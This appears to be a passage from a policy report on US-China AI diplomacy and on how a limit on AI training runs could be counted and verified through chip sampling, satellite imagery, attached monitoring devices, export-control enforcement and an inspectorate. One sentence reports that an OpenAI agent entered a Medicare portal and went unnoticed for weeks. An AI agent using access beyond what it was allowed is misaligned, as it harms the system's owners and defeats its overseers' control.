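The Chinese column comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and from Xinhua. The November date comes from UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published before the session was due.

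The military agreement is broader than the one President Biden made with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House put the 2024 agreement in writing, while the military agreement has no text. Nobody can therefore tell which operations count as "major", or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might simply follow the machine.

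The incident channel has a similar gap. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House's account doesn't define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that a break-in by AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. A hotline would help, but only if the government using it knew about the break-in. OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, so if the portal had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report for most of the summer.

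None of these agreements limits what either country builds, and American officials have said they don't want such limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms-control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

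The dialogue could still be useful preparation for a treaty. A shared test for hacking ability, for example, would give both governments evidence of the danger that they might believe. Working on the test would also bring together the people who would have to settle a treaty's details. An earlier US-China dialogue on AI met in Geneva in May 2024 but never became regular, so a fair first measure of this one is whether it keeps meeting.

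### What a limit could count

A slowdown that governments can check has to limit something they can count. The obvious candidates are chips, data centres, electricity and training runs.

A limit on training runs targets the danger most directly. Inspectors can't see a training run from outside, because it is a computation, but they can see the equipment it needs. The table below estimates this equipment for a 90-day run on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. It assumes that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

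| Size of training run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (the EU's threshold) | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 160,000 | 225 megawatts |

The largest run uses as much power as a small city, and its data centre would be hard to hide. The smallest uses about as much as a factory, but a developer willing to wait a year could complete that run with about 800 chips and little more than one megawatt.

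Each measure also favours one side. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve America's advantage of about nine to one in computing power, so Beijing would probably reject it. An equal cap on the size of each training run would let Chinese developers catch up with American ones at the cap, so Washington might object. A workable deal would probably need both a cap on runs and some limit on total computing power.

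### Checks that work now

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance. A country can use some of them, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records, without its rival's permission. Others require access to the rival's data centres and chip factories, or special features in the chips.

Satellites already work well for monitoring large data centres. They show construction, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and infrared images show heat. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres with satellite images and building permits, without access to classified information. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers.

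People inside the companies could tell the difference. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make them. Western governments had suspicions, but learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. Seventeen years is far too long to wait to discover an AI violation. Chinese engineers may also find it harder to speak out than American ones. The Information reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers would therefore probably reveal more American violations than Chinese ones.

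Inspectors could use well-tested methods if both governments let them in. They could count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and check a random sample. If an operator is misusing 1 percent of the chips at a declared site, and inspectors can tell when a chip is being misused, checking about 300 at random gives them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 200,000. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system based on such sampling, in which chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training and the developer has to show inspectors a training history that explains those records.

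The sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. To recognise misuse, inspectors also need equipment that nobody has yet built at full scale.

### Checks still in development

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

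An attached device could record the data passing between chips and store a digital fingerprint of it that the operator can't later change. The operator declares what the chips were doing. Inspectors then choose a few moments at random and have the operator repeat the calculations from those moments on a small set of computers that both countries trust. If the result doesn't match the fingerprint, the declaration was false. The inspectors never need to take the model away, so the operator can keep its secrets.

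These devices still have several unsolved problems. Large chips don't always produce the same answer twice, so the comparison has to allow small differences without making it easy to hide cheating. Each side will worry that the device is a spying tool. Someone also has to build thousands of devices that can resist tampering by a government with plenty of time and money. The devices' main advantage is that they could be added to existing data centres, whereas features built into chips would have to wait for new chips.

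Checking where a chip is may be easier. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore were really in Shenzhen, a round trip from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025. But Chinese officials had summoned the company that July over suspected back doors in its chips, so Beijing is unlikely to rely on a feature that only an American company understands. The software also wouldn't locate Huawei's chips unless Huawei added something similar.

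### Better algorithms and hidden clusters

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months. If that continued, after two years a training run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what had once taken eight times as much computation. After a little under four years, an ability that had taken 160,000 chips to train would need only 3,200.

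Governments could lower the limit on a schedule, or try to restrict the research itself. Lowering it would cover smaller and smaller clusters, including some that universities and hospitals use. Restricting research is harder to check, because a better algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics. A slowdown would probably reduce the rate of improvement, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

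One proposal deals with this by setting very strict limits from the start. In 2025, David Abecassis and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. The monitoring threshold is this low because 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in about five years. But inspectors would have to keep track of equipment that fits in two server cabinets, and few governments could do that at home, let alone in a rival country.

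The other way to get around a limit is to train on hidden clusters. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s were in one place, they could complete the largest run in the table in about 100 days. The smuggled chips are probably scattered, but developers can do a growing share of training across sites without very fast connections between them. For example, they can have a model practise problems and grade its answers this way. China's own chips add to the uncertainty. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but outsiders can only estimate how many it made.

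A small hidden cluster needn't ruin an agreement, because whoever built it gains little if the permitted developers stay ahead of anything it could train. The danger is a hidden cluster big enough to overtake paused developers before anyone finds it. If a training run took 90 days, inspectors would need to find the violation within weeks.

### What the export-control bureau can find

The work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the closest thing to a test of whether the US government could enforce a limit on chips. The agency has to know where American chips go, who uses them, and whether buyers are telling the truth, often in countries with little reason to help.

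The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a discouraging record of enforcing chip export controls. If the middle estimate is right, 140,000 chips got past it in a year, even though most of the world's best AI chips came from one American company that kept sales records. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, which include some of the main smuggling routes. In fiscal 2023, it made roughly 1,500 checks on buyers worldwide for all types of controlled goods.

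BIS also seems to have lost influence within the administration. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the 16 November rule on renting chips overseas, although it was issued in the Commerce Department's name. Bessent publicly pointed to Commerce when asked why Megaspeed, the data-centre company accused of smuggling, wasn't yet on the trade blacklist. The extra $179 million that BIS has requested for enforcement would pay for roughly 400 to 700 more people, based on what established regulators spend per employee. That would be a large improvement, but BIS would still have to find people who can recognise an AI server from its paperwork.

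BIS's experience in China itself is a little more hopeful. BIS can visit a Chinese buyer only with the help of China's commerce ministry, which for years often delayed visits. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would penalise companies whose governments blocked its checks. Beijing then allowed more checks, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese companies off its list of buyers it could not verify. China therefore accepts some inspections when refusing them would bring penalties on its companies. But these visits checked whether purchased goods were where they should be, and inspecting a leading developer's computers would be far more sensitive.

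Export controls may also make inspections harder to negotiate. A list of every large Chinese data centre would help inspectors check a treaty, but American officials could also use it to decide which companies to cut off, and the armed forces could use it to choose targets in a crisis. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing would probably want some relief from chip controls before it handed over such a list.

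### What an inspectorate would need

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, shows the staff and money that permanent inspection takes. Its few hundred inspectors carry out about 3,000 inspections and similar checks a year at more than 1,300 sites, on a regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff.

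An AI inspectorate might be a similar size. If it had to visit 500 large data centres twice a year, sending four inspectors for a week each time, it would need 4,000 weeks of inspectors' work a year. That would take 200 inspectors if each worked 20 weeks a year in the field. With two support staff per inspector, it would employ 600 people and cost between $150 million and $260 million a year at the rates of US regulators. This is many times CAISI's budget, but little compared with what developers spend on the data centres.

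Two visits a year would miss many 90-day training runs. The IAEA covers similar gaps between visits with seals, cameras and surprise inspections, and an AI inspectorate would need the attached devices to do the same. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job, because uranium and plutonium don't become more powerful each year, and a gram of either is detectable in a way that a copied model isn't.

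The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles is a closer political parallel, because two rivals inspected each other. Each could station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories to check large vehicles as they left. A similar team at the few factories that make advanced AI chips could count new chips before they went to data centres and became harder to track. This would require cooperation from Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, and from China to inspect Huawei's suppliers.

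The Pentagon set up an agency for the missile inspections in January 1988, less than five months before the treaty took effect. It could draw on military officers who already knew missiles and spoke Russian. Governments have no similar pool of experts for AI. CAISI is already too small to handle American models, and UK AISI doesn't audit data centres. Governments that might want a treaty in 2028 would have to start training inspectors and testing the devices well before they knew whether there would be a treaty.

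The US government could do much of that preparation without Beijing's consent. It could pay for a trial of attached devices at an American data centre and invite outside teams to try to cheat them. It could also make American developers declare their large clusters, which would help domestic regulators whatever China did. An American system that Chinese experts could examine would give Beijing some of the confidence it needs to cooperate in the assurance game.

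The two governments could then exchange lists of their data centres above, say, 100 megawatts. Each could check the other's list against its own satellite images within a few months, without sending anyone inside. Each side probably knows about most of the other's sites already, so the lists would reveal little. A site missing from a list would be an early warning that the other side might be dishonest, before either country had slowed down.
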